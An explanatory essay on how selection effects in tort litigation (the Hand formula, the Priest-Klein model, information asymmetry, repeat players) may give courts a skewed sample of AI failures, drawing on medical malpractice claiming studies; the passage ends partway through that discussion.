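# Do lawsuits give courts a biased sample of AI failures?

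## How lawsuits set safety standards, and what a representative sample would be

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, judges have made most of it case by case, though legislatures can change it by statute. It covers a new technology, such as artificial intelligence, from the first day, before anyone has passed a law about it. When an AI system injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the company that built it or the business that used it should pay.

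Other companies hear of that decision from their lawyers and insurers, and some of them change what they build. A judge-made standard is an expectation of care that develops in this way, from court decisions, verdicts and settlements rather than from a statute or an agency's rule.

Very few AI failures reach a judge, and those that do are not a random sample. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, and decide it is worth the cost of a lawsuit. Statisticians call the resulting difference between the observed cases and the whole population a selection effect. If the difference is large, judges may be setting standards for an entire industry from a small, unrepresentative set of its accidents.

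### From one dispute to a general expectation

Most injury suits allege negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that harm followed. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law-review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that currently clearly applies to AI developers.

"Reasonable" is a vague word, and the best-known attempt to sharpen it comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom, and it sank. Two tugs with pumps were at hand and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the afternoon before and nobody was on board to see the leak. The question was whether the barge's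 owner should bear part of the loss. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote for the federal appeals court in New York that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

This is the Hand formula. With invented figures: if a mishap has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, so a precaution that prevents it for $5,000 is due and one that costs $20,000 is not. (Strictly, P should be only the part of the probability that the precaution removes.)

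Hand put no figures into the formula, and his ruling was narrow. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, it was fair to expect a barge to have an attendant on board during daylight working hours. He left the night hours open and added that local custom might settle them. Lawyers nevertheless now use the formula as a general account of negligence.

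Before stating the formula, Hand reviewed more than a dozen earlier decisions on absent attendants and found no general rule in them. Those decisions concerned boats that had been in accidents. The courts had no records of unattended barges that stayed safely moored, yet P, the probability that an unattended barge breaks away, depends on those barges as much as on the ones that did. Hand could fill the gap with common knowledge about harbours, but a judge estimating how often a language model gives dangerous advice has much less common knowledge to draw on.

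Rulings affect later cases through precedent. A trial court's judgment binds only the parties, but when an appeals court explains its decision in a published opinion, the lower courts under it must follow that reasoning in later cases or explain why the new case is different. Courts elsewhere may adopt the reasoning too.

A court can also set a standard higher than an industry's own. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, an earlier opinion by the same judge (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs, each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast, ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge with its cargo. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but the captains missed them because their own radio sets, the only ones on board, did not work. Four other tows on the same route had taken shelter, and at least some of their masters had received a forecast.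 The tug owner argued that the trade had not generally adopted radios. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

The second remark went further than the facts required. Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all" about radios. One line supplied them, and the others left the matter to their crews. The court therefore only had to side with the more careful line, not condemn a practice that everyone followed. Later courts and teachers have nonetheless cited the case for the broad proposition that a court can find an entire industry's practice negligent.

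Negligence concerns a defendant's conduct, while products liability concerns the thing sold. The most far-reaching products liability claim is design defect. Every copy of a product shares its design, so a finding of defect in one injured person's suit calls the whole product line into question. Plaintiffs often prove a design defect by pointing to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Some courts instead weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, or ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect. Whether an AI model is a "product" at all remains open. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled the point even for ordinary software.

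Following a published technical standard does not seem to remove this uncertainty for companies. For *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) searched a legal database for reported American decisions that discuss industry standards in a relevant way, and examined the 107 they found. In those cases compliance was almost never conclusive, and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Judges treated a standard as one piece of evidence, and much of the argument was about what it could be used to show. One court let a plaintiff use a standard newer than the machine to show that a safer design had been feasible. Another refused to accept a standard published in 1975 as proof of what engineers widely knew in 1974.

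There are exceptions. A Michigan statute, since repealed, shielded makers of federally approved drugs from liability in most circumstances, and federal safety rules sometimes override state claims that would require a different design. Pennsylvania, by contrast, excludes evidence of compliance from strict-liability design-defect trials. Hurwitz and Lu do not call their collection comprehensive, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the case analysis from their outlines and summaries, which they then revised, so the survey is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact frequency. The pattern fits *The T.J. Hooper*. An AI developer that has followed the voluntary risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, can tell a jury so, but it probably cannot rely on compliance to avoid liability.

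Hurwitz and Lu also describe a cycle in older technologies such as railways and cars. Accidents expose weaknesses, lawsuits publicize them, the industry writes better practice into its standards, and courts then use those standards to help judge whether care was reasonable. If this is right, and the accidents that lead to lawsuits are unrepresentative, that bias can pass into the written standards and then into the next round of cases.

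Much of this influence needs no written opinion. A jury gives no reasons, but every similar company can learn from a large verdict what a similar accident might cost. A settlement, an agreement that ends a dispute without a judgment and often on confidential terms, changes the conduct of the company that pays and of any competitor that learns of it. Insurers spread the effect because they set premiums partly from past claims and can make particular precautions a condition of cover. Hurwitz and Lu count insurers among the bodies that turn common practice into de facto standards. They also remark that settlement of the early chatbot suits may slow the growth of precedent while speeding up changes in what companies do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, likewise expect the threat of long litigation to shape developers' behaviour even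 without a judgment.

The relevant sample therefore includes more than published opinions. It also includes suits that settled and claims that a company paid before anyone sued. It excludes harms that nobody claimed for, because insurers have no record of those either.

### Where cases drop out

Several steps separate an AI failure from a published court opinion, and cases drop out at each one. A failure may cause no harm, or none that anyone notices. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Other harms, such as damage to the information that voters rely on, are hard to describe as an injury to one person. A harm spread thinly over many people may also give none of them enough reason to sue.

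Even people who notice a harm often do nothing about it, so a study of filed cases alone misses their grievances. Miller and Sarat, in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, surveyed American households to estimate how often a grievance becomes a claim against somebody and how often a claim becomes a dispute. They counted only matters that an ordinary civil court could have heard, and modelled each step separately because both the household and the type of problem might affect whether people take it. Kritzer (2011), in *The antecedents of disputes*, reviews the research on these early stages, which by then covered a fairly large number of countries.

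The next step is the decision to file, and the law rules out some suits. The harm has to be cognizable, meaning that existing law allows someone to sue over it. Negligence law protects people well against bodily injury and property damage, but only in narrow circumstances against purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, and a model that draws a child into sexualized conversation and causes severe distress. Under existing negligence doctrine, the developer would owe neither victim a duty of care, however careless it had been. Even a victim with a good claim must usually gather evidence that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan argues that the cost of doing so lowers the settlement such a victim can expect and may deter some from suing.

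A filed case then has to survive motions to end it before trial. The judge may dismiss it because the alleged facts, even if true, would not entitle the plaintiff to anything, or may end it later because the evidence is too thin for a jury. Some influential opinions come out of this stage, so a case can shape the law without a trial. Few cases reach one. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* reports that 1,681 of 407,379 federal civil cases, or 0.4%, reached trial in the year to September 2025. The share was 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The number of trials also fell, from 9,263, so more filings cannot be the only reason for the lower share.

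Trials were even rarer in personal-injury suits between citizens of different states, excluding road accidents, medical cases and accidents at sea, with 115 trials among 162,125 cases. This figure should be treated with some caution because thousands of near-identical claims over one product can inflate the number of cases in a given year. The tables also exclude state courts, which hear most injury suits.

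A case produces a published appellate opinion only if the losing side thinks an appeal is worth the money and the appeals court thinks its decision is worth publishing. In the same year, according to U.S. Courts, 85.9% of the opinions and orders that decided federal appeals on the merits were unpublished. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* counts 3,420 precedential opinions from the twelve regional courts in fiscal 2025, covering every subject from immigration to crime. A handful of such opinions on AI injuries would be enough to guide hundreds of trial judges.

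### Representative of what?

Whether these litigated failures are a biased sample depends on the reference population, the full set of failures they are compared with. There are at least three reasonable choices.

One representative sample would count every failure equally. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to know how often AI systems go wrong and in what ways. It is a poor guide to where precautions are worth most, because trivial errors, such as wrong answers about a shop's opening hours, will far outnumber serious ones, such as a wrong drug dose.

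Another option is to weight failures by expected harm, which is probability multiplied by loss. This matches the right-hand side of the Hand formula and is the natural choice if the purpose of liability is to reduce harm. It gives weight to near misses and to possible disasters that have not yet happened. Lawsuits cannot represent these directly, because a court needs an injured plaintiff.

The remaining choice is the future conduct that the rule will govern. A precedent applies to later cases, which may involve systems quite different from the one that caused the original injury. Even the tugboat case had such a gap. Hand observed in 1932 that a good radio set could "now" be had cheaply, but he was judging a voyage made in 1928. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years, sometimes decades, can pass between the filing of a tort claim and final judgment, which is long enough for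 several generations of AI models. A representative sample of failures from 2024 could therefore still be a bad sample for a rule that will mostly apply to systems in 2030.

The three measures can give different results, so a docket (the list of cases before a court) may be skewed by one but not another. Expected harm is the most useful measure for judging safety incentives. To take an invented example, suppose AI failures come in two types. Type A causes expected losses of 40 a year, and victims sue over 20% of them. Type B causes expected losses of 60 a year, and victims sue over 1%.

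| | Expected loss per year | Share litigated | Loss that reaches court | Share of docket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 40 | 20% | 8 | 93% |
| Type B | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | 7% |

Type A causes 40% of the harm and makes up 93% of the docket. If victims instead litigated 1% of both types, the docket would be 40% A and 60% B, matching their shares of the harm. Developers would pay for only 1% of losses, so deterrence would be very weak, but there would be no skew. Under-deterrence means too little litigation of every kind, while skew means that some kinds of failure get too much weight relative to others. A legal system can have either problem or both.

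Suppose a design change halves type A losses but raises type B losses by half, perhaps because it makes a system more cautious in the situations that lead to lawsuits and less reliable elsewhere. Type A falls by 20 and type B rises by 30, so the change does net harm of 10. If developers pay for every loss that reaches court, the change cuts their bill from 8.6 to 4.9 under the skewed docket, which gives them good reason to make it. If 1% of all losses were litigated instead, the change would raise their bill from 1.0 to 1.1, which would give them a weak incentive to avoid it.

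Uniform under-deterrence also has a simple remedy in theory, multiplying damages by 100, but no single multiplier corrects skew. If all damages in the skewed case were raised until developers paid 100 in total, they would pay about 93 for type A and 7 for type B.

A judge who applies the Hand formula to a type A failure can decide that case correctly no matter how many similar cases are on the docket, so not every court needs to see a representative sample of failures. A skewed sample does harm when developers shift limited safety effort toward whatever gets them sued, when judges apply a rule made for type A failures to type B, and when anyone treats the frequency of lawsuits as the frequency of harm.

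The example concerns selection by kind of harm, which mostly happens before filing, when victims fail to notice an injury, cannot trace it or have no right to sue over it. Selection by closeness mostly happens at settlement. If both sides expect the same result, they can save legal fees by settling, so the disputes that go on to trial tend to be those whose outcome is hard to predict. The Priest-Klein model makes this idea precise. Each kind of selection also happens at the other stage, since lawyers turn away weak cases before filing, and trial rates vary with the type of suit and the parties. In the federal figures, the trial rate for road-accident injury suits was 0.7% when the parties were citizens of different states and 3.6% when the United States government was a party.

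Still, the two forms of selection raise different concerns. A court that hears only the close cases about some kind of failure may misjudge how often defendants are at fault, but it sees the conduct near the line it has to draw between fault and no fault. When selection by kind keeps a type of failure out of court altogether, no judge is asked to draw that line.

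## Models of which disputes go to trial

Settling is usually cheaper than going to trial, so economists treat a trial as a failed negotiation and ask why it failed. In some of their models, the cases that reach trial are mostly borderline, while in others they are mostly cases that the better-informed side expects to win.

### When no settlement can satisfy both sides

William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out the basic condition for a trial in the early 1970s. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) derive it from the settlements each side would accept. Let J be the damages that a winning plaintiff receives. The plaintiff estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning at Pp, and the defendant estimates it at Pd. A trial costs the plaintiff Cp and the defendant Cd, while settling costs them Sp and Sd, mostly in lawyers' time.

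On average, the plaintiff expects to take home Pp × J − Cp from a trial. A settlement avoids Cp but costs Sp, so the smallest payment the plaintiff will accept is

Pp × J − Cp + Sp

The defendant expects a trial to cost Pd × J + Cd, and will therefore pay at most

Pd × J + Cd − Sd

When the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum, no payment suits both and the case goes to trial. Write C for the two sides' trial costs added together and S for their combined settlement costs. Rearranging the terms and dividing by J gives

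Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

The left side is the gap between the two estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. The right side is the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages.

Suppose, using invented figures, that J is $1 million and that each side would spend $150,000 on a trial or $50,000 on a settlement. Then C − S is $200,000, and its ratio to J is 20%. If the plaintiff estimates its chance of winning at 60% and the defendant estimates the plaintiff's chance at 50%, the plaintiff will accept $500,000 or more and the defendant will pay up to $600,000, so they can settle. If the defendant estimates the plaintiff's chance at only 30%, the defendant will pay at most $400,000, and they cannot settle.

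A dispute goes to trial when the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant about the plaintiff's chances. A strong case still settles if both sides agree on its strength. If both put the plaintiff's chance at 90%, they settle for something near $900,000. The size of the claim also matters, because the gap between the two estimates must exceed the ratio of legal costs to damages. With the same costs and damages of $150,000, that ratio is 133%, and no two probabilities can differ by that much. Unless legal costs shrink along with the claim, small injuries will not reach trial even when the victim complains.

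The condition assumes that both sides care only about average outcomes, not about risk. Lee and Klerman (2016) also note in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that two sides that bargain hard may fail to agree even when some payment would suit both, so some trials will happen even when the condition is not met.

### Why borderline cases go to trial

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, proposed an explanation for the disagreement. They placed each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The legal standard is a threshold on that line, and plaintiffs win every case past it and lose all others. Both sides know where the threshold is but not exactly where their own case lies. Each estimates the case's position with an independent error that follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ,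 then uses that estimate to calculate the probability that the case lies past the threshold.

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates the idea with a road accident. The driver is liable if the car was going over the 30 mph limit. The driver remembers glancing at the speedometer, the injured person saw the car coming, and both have the same evidence from skid marks and witnesses. Suppose σ is 5 mph. In each row below, the two sides' estimates of the car's speed differ by exactly that much.

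| Plaintiff's estimate of the speed | Defendant's estimate | Pp | Pd | Gap | Result if the cost ratio is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 25 mph | 50% | 16% | 34 points | Trial |
| 20 mph | 15 mph | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points | No trial |
| 45 mph | 40 mph | 99.9% | 98% | 2 points | Settlement |

The first two rows are Klerman and Lee's numbers expressed in miles per hour, and the last row is their mirror image. One standard deviation of disagreement puts the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning 34 percentage points apart when the plaintiff's estimate sits on the threshold, and about 2 points apart when it lies two standard deviations away. Most of a bell curve's area is near the middle, so a small shift there moves a lot of probability across the threshold, while a shift far away moves only a thin tail. In the 30 mph case, the plaintiff wants at least $400,000 and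 the defendant will pay no more than about $260,000. In the 45 mph case, they can settle anywhere between about $900,000 and $1.08 million.

In the 20 mph case, a plaintiff with a 2% chance of winning $1 million would not spend $150,000 on a trial, and a defendant who realizes this can ignore the claim. But Priest and Klein assumed that the plaintiff can always credibly threaten to go to trial. Klerman and colleagues dropped that assumption, specified how the two sides bargain, and still found that borderline cases are usually the most likely to go to trial.

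The cost ratio also matters. Priest and Klein used one third in their simulations, and at that level the 30 mph case only just reaches trial. They chose one third because American injury lawyers usually charge that share of the damages. Klerman and Lee point out that clients pay the same share after a settlement as after a verdict, so the fee is not an extra cost of going to trial. The one-third figure also leaves out the defendant's costs. If the true ratio is lower, smaller disagreements will lead to trials, and judges will see a wider range of cases.

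### Which of Priest and Klein's predictions hold

Priest and Klein argued from graphs and simulations, and more than thirty years passed before Lee and Klerman published proofs. Lee and Klerman also distinguished several claims that readers had tended to conflate.

The most general hypothesis, the trial selection hypothesis, holds that disputes that go to trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. Lee and Klerman proved it for any smooth spread of disputes along the line, and it also holds in later models that start from different assumptions. The known exception is a model in *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018). Helland, Klerman and Lee built it after finding that settlements and court awards in a set of New York cases were about equal on average, but they also showed that versions of the standard models could fit the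 same data.

Under the famous fifty-percent limit hypothesis, the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches 50% as both sides' estimates become more accurate. When estimates are accurate, only cases very near the threshold produce enough disagreement for a trial, and about as many of them lie on one side as on the other. Lee and Klerman proved the hypothesis for parties with equal stakes, whatever the overall mix of disputes. But at the limit itself there are no trials, because nobody disagrees. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to the limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% had settled. However, judges end many cases on motions. According to Klerman and Lee, about two thirds is a better estimate of the American settlement rate, and in other countries the rate is often 20% or less. Litigants' errors are therefore probably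 too large for the limit to be a good guide.

The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is another reading of Priest and Klein that does not depend on a limit. On this reading, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. The hypothesis is true when the parties' estimates are very accurate. When the estimates are less accurate, Lee and Klerman could prove it only for disputes that follow certain regular patterns, such as a bell curve, and they found other patterns for which it fails.

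Under the asymmetric stakes hypothesis, the side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials. Lee and Klerman's example is product liability, where losing can damage a manufacturer's reputation and help the next plaintiff. In the 30 mph case, if losing would cost the defendant $2 million, half of it in damages and half in later claims, the most it will pay to settle rises from about $260,000 to about $420,000. The plaintiff still wants $400,000, so a case that would have gone to trial now settles. With these figures, a defendant that puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 40% or more will settle however confident the plaintiff is. The defendant therefore wins a disproportionate share of the remaining trials. Lee and Klerman proved the hypothesis in the limit, and for any level of error if disputes are spread evenly along the line.

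Priest and Klein also thought selection was so strong that the win rate would stay roughly constant even if the law changed. Klerman and Lee call this the no inferences hypothesis and reject it. Outside the model's limiting case, selection is only partial, so a change in the law can affect the win rate, though not always in the expected direction. Lee and Klerman report that in one version of the model, a change in the law that favours plaintiffs can lower the share of trials they win if both sides estimate very accurately and know the overall mix of disputes. The win rate in AI trials would therefore give some information about the law, but it would not measure the share of developers at fault.

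### When one side knows more

Priest and Klein assumed that both sides have equally good information. This is implausible in many injury suits. A surgeon, for example, usually knows more than the patient about what happened during an operation. *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Hylton, 1993) predicts that plaintiffs will win less than half of trials where defendants are better informed, and more than half where plaintiffs are better informed.

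The screening model, which Ivan P'ng and Lucian Bebchuk developed in the early 1980s, shows how this can happen. In Bebchuk's version, the defendant knows the plaintiff's true chance of winning, while the plaintiff knows only how common strong and weak cases are. The plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. For example, with the same $1 million claim and costs as before, half of all defendants might have been careless and have an 80% chance of losing, while the other half were careful and have a 20% chance.

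A careless defendant will pay up to $900,000 to avoid a trial, and a careful one up to $300,000. If the plaintiff demands $300,000, all defendants pay. If the plaintiff demands $900,000, careless defendants pay and careful ones go to trial. The plaintiff chooses the higher demand because it brings in an average of $450,000 after costs, compared with $250,000 for the lower one. As a result, plaintiffs win only 20% of the cases that go to trial, though they would have won half if every case had.

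That 20% comes entirely from the invented figures. If careful defendants had a 30% chance of losing, plaintiffs would win 30% of trials. In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, Shavell (1996) proved that plaintiffs can win any share of trials in a simple model of this type, and that the settled cases could have had any other win rate if they had gone to trial. Gelbach (2016) showed that plaintiffs can also win any share of trials under the Landes, Posner and Gould condition.

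In Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's (1986) model, the informed side makes the offer instead, which economists call signaling. A careless defendant wants to pass for a careful one by offering little. The plaintiff has to reject low offers fairly often to make that bluff unprofitable, so careful defendants go to trial more often than careless ones. In both models, an informed defendant with an overwhelmingly good case is especially likely to go to trial, whereas in Priest and Klein's model that case settles.

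Most real disputes are somewhere in between. Klerman and colleagues give the example of a dismissed employee who sues for discrimination. The employee knows more about how the supervisor behaved, the employer knows more about how other workers performed, and each can find out some of what the other knows. In their model of this kind of overlapping information, borderline cases again tended to go to trial, but whoever made the final offer won more often. A plaintiff who makes the final offer settles nearly all the cases they would probably lose, and so wins more than half of the trials. One side can therefore win most trials even when the evidence in each case is fairly balanced.

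The two families of models also predict different win rates as trials become rarer. The win rate approaches 50% in Priest and Klein's model, but 0% or 100% in models where only one side is informed. Waldfogel (1998) tested these predictions in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, and Priest and Klein's model did better.

### Defendants with many similar cases

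In these models the two sides mostly argue about money, but some defendants also care about the precedent a case will set. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguishes "one-shotters", such as an accident victim, from "repeat players", such as an insurance company. A one-shotter wants the best result in the present case and has no reason to worry about later ones. A repeat player has less at stake in any single case and may face hundreds more under the same rule. It can therefore settle cases that look likely to produce a bad precedent and fight or appeal those likely to produce a good one. Galanter expected this to skew precedent in favour of repeat players, even if every judge is impartial.

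His best example comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers and their dealers. The Good Faith Act allowed dealers to sue, and the manufacturers wanted courts to interpret it narrowly. A manufacturer could afford to spend, say, $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case that it could have settled for $10,000. Manufacturers settled the cases where the facts favoured the dealer, and defended or appealed the rest. Most dealers cared more about money than precedent, so they took the settlements. This led to a series of decisions that favoured the manufacturers.

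Government lawyers are selective too. Galanter cites figures for the Solicitor General, who decides which cases the United States government takes to the Supreme Court. That office appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could have, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

Galanter's argument goes further than the asymmetric stakes hypothesis, in which the defendant only fears a bad judgment. His repeat player also values a good judgment, so it has reason to refuse any settlement in a case likely to produce one, as well as to overpay to settle a case it is likely to lose.

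Galanter called his essay speculative and listed several limits. Few lawsuits depend on a disagreement about what the rule is. A company's staff do not always serve its long-term interest. For example, an insurance manager may let a large claim go to trial because approving a large settlement would look bad. Plaintiffs' lawyers also tell each other what defendants have paid, so settlements also have a kind of precedent value.

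Later scholars disagreed about the evidence. Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, wrote that nobody had yet shown that repeat play is important in litigation. *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* disagrees and cites a large body of research in which repeat players do better. Much of that research, though, simply treats organizations as repeat players and individuals as one-shotters. Organizations are also usually richer, so it is hard to tell whether they do better because of experience or money.

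### A developer that holds the logs

An AI company that faces many injury claims seems to fit both the screening model and Galanter's argument. This is an inference from the models, not a finding about actual suits.

Suppose several hundred people say a chatbot harmed them. Each may have a copy of their own conversations, but the developer has all of them, along with its test results and any warnings its staff wrote before release. It therefore knows much better than any one plaintiff whether a failure was a freak event or a known problem, which makes it the informed defendant. It is also a repeat player, because a ruling in one suit will affect the others.

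Suppose again that losing costs the developer $2 million, including $1 million in later claims, and that winning saves it $500,000 by discouraging some of those claims. If the developer estimates from its internal records that it has a 60% chance of losing, it will pay up to $1.1 million to settle, which is more than the plaintiff is asking for. If it estimates a 10% chance, it expects to gain $100,000 from a trial even after legal costs, so it will pay nothing to settle. Cases with damaging internal records would then settle, often confidentially, while those with reassuring records would end in verdicts and opinions. Someone who read only the opinions would overestimate how careful developers are.

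This effect could be weaker in American courts, where plaintiffs can demand relevant documents before trial. Once they have the logs, both sides have most of the same information. The developer can avoid this by settling its worst cases before it has to hand over the logs, but only if it knows which cases those are and the plaintiffs agree to settle.

Galanter noted that repeat players have less control over which cases settle when people care more about official vindication than about money. A family that wants a public finding of fault, for example, may turn down a generous offer. Law firms with many such clients are also repeat players, but the client decides whether to settle.

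Priest and Klein, and many later writers, assume that every case either settles or goes to trial, which leaves out early rulings on motions. A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's alleged facts as true, so the developer's private knowledge of what happened should affect the ruling less. The developer can still settle before the judge rules, but at that stage it has to guess mainly about the law.

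Predicting how a court will rule is harder in a new field. Priest and Klein assumed that both sides know where the legal threshold is. Nobody yet knows exactly how much care courts will require of a chatbot developer, so a company could have every relevant fact and still misjudge its chances. When the two sides make larger errors, the cases that go to trial cover a wider range of conduct. The first AI cases tried may therefore be less selected than later ones, which is mildly reassuring because early cases often shape how later ones are decided.

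### What the selected cases do to the law

If Priest and Klein are right, selection may help judges, since borderline cases show them where the rule is unclear. Priest argued in an earlier paper (1980) that courts decide such cases for plaintiffs about as often as for defendants, so new decisions don't change the law in any predictable direction. On this view, a court can set a sensible standard from a very unrepresentative set of cases.

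The benefit is smaller than it looks, because a case can be borderline for reasons unrelated to the rule. In the road accident, the rule is clear and the parties dispute the car's speed. A trial over whether a warning appeared on one user's screen might be just as hard to predict, but other developers would learn nothing from it about whether they need such a warning.

Hylton (2005), in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, combines the screening model with Priest's argument. When defendants are better informed, innocent ones tend to litigate to judgment and guilty ones tend to settle. Over time, published decisions accumulate examples of conduct that was not negligent. Judges then appear to favour defendants, although they may be applying the standard neutrally. Some historians have accused nineteenth-century American judges of favouring the railways, and Hylton suggests that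 selection could have produced the same pattern. The result holds even when the two sides have unequal stakes.

Hylton thinks this process may have changed the rule itself in medicine, where courts now judge doctors mainly by the customs of their profession. That rule may have emerged because earlier decisions approved so many specific practices that the list of them replaced the vaguer test of reasonable care.

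Hylton regards this kind of selection as generally helpful, though not as a guarantee of good rules. A defendant who knows they took proper care is well placed to explain which precautions make sense, and litigation brings that knowledge into the law. But if a litigant's advantage is knowing a judge's prejudices, those prejudices enter the law instead, at least until the other side learns about them.

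The argument for deferring to industry custom is weaker for AI than for medicine. Hylton defends the medical custom rule partly because market pressure already pushes doctors toward sensible methods. It is less clear that market pressure does the same for AI developers, especially when the person harmed is not the customer. Deferring to industry practice would also reverse *The T.J. Hooper*, where Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt precautions. Judges who mainly see careful developers may learn a lot about what precautions cost, which is B in the Hand formula, but much less about how often harm follows when a developer omits them.

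All of these models start with a dispute, but someone must first decide to make a claim. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (Eisenberg and Farber, 1996) models that decision. It assumes that individuals differ more than corporations do in how costly they find it to sue, and derives different trial rates for suits by individuals and corporations. The model still begins with people who have a potential claim and can weigh it. A person who never learns that an AI system caused a loss has no estimate Pp to compare with the developer's, so the models cannot show how much harm never leads to a complaint.

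## Litigated and unlitigated harms compared in older fields

To count harms that nobody complains about, researchers have to start with injuries instead of lawsuits. Most accidents leave no central record, but hospitals record every patient's treatment, including that of patients who never learn that anything went wrong. Doctors can read these records years later and judge whether careless treatment caused an injury, so some of the best evidence on how many injuries lead to a claim comes from medical malpractice.

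### From injury to claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study used the medical records of a random sample of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched these records with statewide data on malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, and eight of them had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share who filed was about 1.5%, with a confidence interval of 0% to 3.2%.

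The state had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. This ratio does not mean that 13% of victims claimed, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients in whose records the reviewers had found no negligent injury.

New York in the mid-1980s was also an unusual place to study, because malpractice claims and insurance premiums were surging. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the New York study with 1992 records from two states where doctors faced about half as many claims. Nurses and then doctors reviewed 14,700 records. The doctors rated on a six-point scale how confident they were that treatment had caused an injury and that the treatment was negligent. The researchers then searched insurers' files for any demand for compensation, whether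 or not it became a lawsuit. The results were much like New York's.

| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a negligent injury | 280 | 161 |
| Those who claimed | 8 | 4 |
| Estimated chance that a negligent injury leads to a claim | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Claims in which reviewers found no negligent injury | 39 of 47 | 14 of 18 |

Serious injuries were only slightly more likely to lead to a claim. In Utah and Colorado, the chance of a claim was 3.8% when negligence caused significant or major disability.

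Malpractice claims are not made against doctors at random, although the last row of the table might suggest they are. In the Utah and Colorado sample, 2.5% of patients with a negligent injury claimed, compared with about 0.1% of everyone else, which made injured patients in the first group roughly 26 times as likely to claim. But patients without a negligent injury outnumbered those with one 90 to 1, so they still made most of the claims.

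Reviewers probably also missed some negligence. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* (2005) argues that the New York study gives strong evidence that most victims do not claim, but much weaker evidence that most claims are invalid. The reviewers read hospital records, so a patient who sued because a clinic had failed to spot a cancer could appear to have had excellent care. The Harvard team itself listed 17 doubtful claims. If all of them involved negligence, the share of valid claims would rise from 17% to about 50%, but more than nine in ten of the known victims would still not have claimed.

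Victims who claim differ from those who do not. Studdert and colleagues compared 109 Colorado patients who had a negligent injury and did not claim with 256 people who claimed over treatment in the same year. The non-claimants were 60 years old on average and the claimants 41. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covered 58% of the non-claimants and 16% of the claimants. After adjustment for other differences, being 75 or older, having Medicare or Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and having only a minor disability were each associated with not claiming. Low income was too, but that result was not statistically significant.

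Lawyers' fees are a plausible explanation. They are usually a share of the damages, and lost earnings are often a large part of a malpractice award. A retired patient has no earnings to lose and fewer years of life to claim for, so the case may not be worth a lawyer's time however careless the doctor was. Some old and very ill patients may also not realize that their treatment made them worse, rather than their illness.

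The comparison is imperfect, because nobody checked whether the 256 claimants had suffered negligence. Still, it is good evidence that claims are skewed as well as too few. A hospital that learned about its mistakes only from claims would hear too little about older patients, and might spend too little on the precautions that matter most to them, such as preventing falls.

### From claim to trial

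When a patient makes a claim, the insurer opens a file and keeps it whether the claim settles or goes to court. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors read a random sample of 1,452 closed files from five American insurers. The doctors assessed whether a medical error had caused the patient's injury, which is not quite the same as whether anyone was negligent. They judged that there was an error in 63% of the claims that involved an injury.

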